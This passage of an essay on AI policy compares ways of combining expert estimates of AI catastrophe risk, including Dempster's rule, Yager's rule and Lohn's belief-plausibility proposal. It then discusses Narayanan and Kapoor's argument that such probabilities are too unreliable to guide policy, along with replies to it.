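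The 4.2% is exactly what the multiplicative pool gives with a prior of 50%. With a prior of 5%, it would give 45.6%. Dempster's rule therefore doesn't remove the need for a prior, although its different terminology makes that need easier to miss.

Yager's rule is more cautious, but its result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines the estimates. If the analyst treats each panel member's probability as evidence for catastrophe and the remainder as evidence against it, combining the 0.1% and 5% estimates first and then adding the 50% estimate gives a belief of 2.5% and a plausibility of 50%. Adding the 0.1% estimate last instead gives a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 2.6%. The analyst can avoid this dependence on order by combining all three at once, which gives a belief of 0.0025% and a plausibility of 52.5%.

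For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling instead. With the experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of about 75%. (Lohn cites external Bayesianity as an advantage but uses the term for the order in which an analyst combines experts, which isn't its standard meaning.)

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. If one expert assigns 99% to takeover and 1% to an engineered plague, and another assigns 99% to nuclear war and 1% to the plague, Dempster's rule makes the plague certain, because it is the only outcome neither expert has ruled out. Experts also have much less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probabilities.

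Lohn's practical proposal is more useful than the formulas. Officials would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. The answers would distinguish a sceptic who says 0.1% after finding a flaw in the argument for catastrophe from one who says 0.1% because nobody has made a convincing argument. High plausibility shouldn't by itself justify costly action, since nearly any event that people know little about is highly plausible in this sense.

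### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should ignore these numbers however analysts combine them. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. The third is personal judgment, which would be more persuasive if forecasters had a record of judging such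 risks well.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record is possible. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first always reports it, but the second never reports less than 1%. Someone would have to check about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would get the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. No AI expert has answered close to 1,000 resolved questions about rare events, so the objection still holds, though less strongly.

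Narayanan and Kapoor think pooling doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters may share the same biases. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05%, though the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. But the average is the correct number for a choice like Ord's gamble, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

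Their objection is also about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models burdens particular people and companies, and owes them a better reason than a survey average. They fear that multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives would seem to justify almost any restriction.

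Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. *AI as normal technology* lists early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better technical expertise in government and defences against known threats. They add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. They set a higher bar for measures that take effect before there is clear evidence of harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking.

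The usual reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. If a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked why they were confident of that when the uncertainty is so great, and whether policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

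They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, and it explains why a government might reject a restriction that a cost-benefit calculation would favour. The principle doesn't help a government choose between policies that restrict nobody, such as two research programmes competing for the same money.

A decision implies much less about the risk than a published estimate does. Rejecting the policy above implies that the risk is below 1%, but it could be 0.5% or one in a million. Officials may therefore be able to act without a precise figure, but they still need to know what the figure covers, including whether it assumes precautions. Another reader pointed out that people would try to deflect an asteroid if they found one heading for Earth, so a low overall risk of impact would be no reason to stop looking.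 For AI, the risk without any precautions is hard even to define, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

Some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend still require a choice between threat models. They say that releasing models openly and promoting competition would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Suppose open release lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if they are right about AI and raises it by five points if they are wrong. It then reduces the overall risk only if the chance that they are wrong is below one in six.
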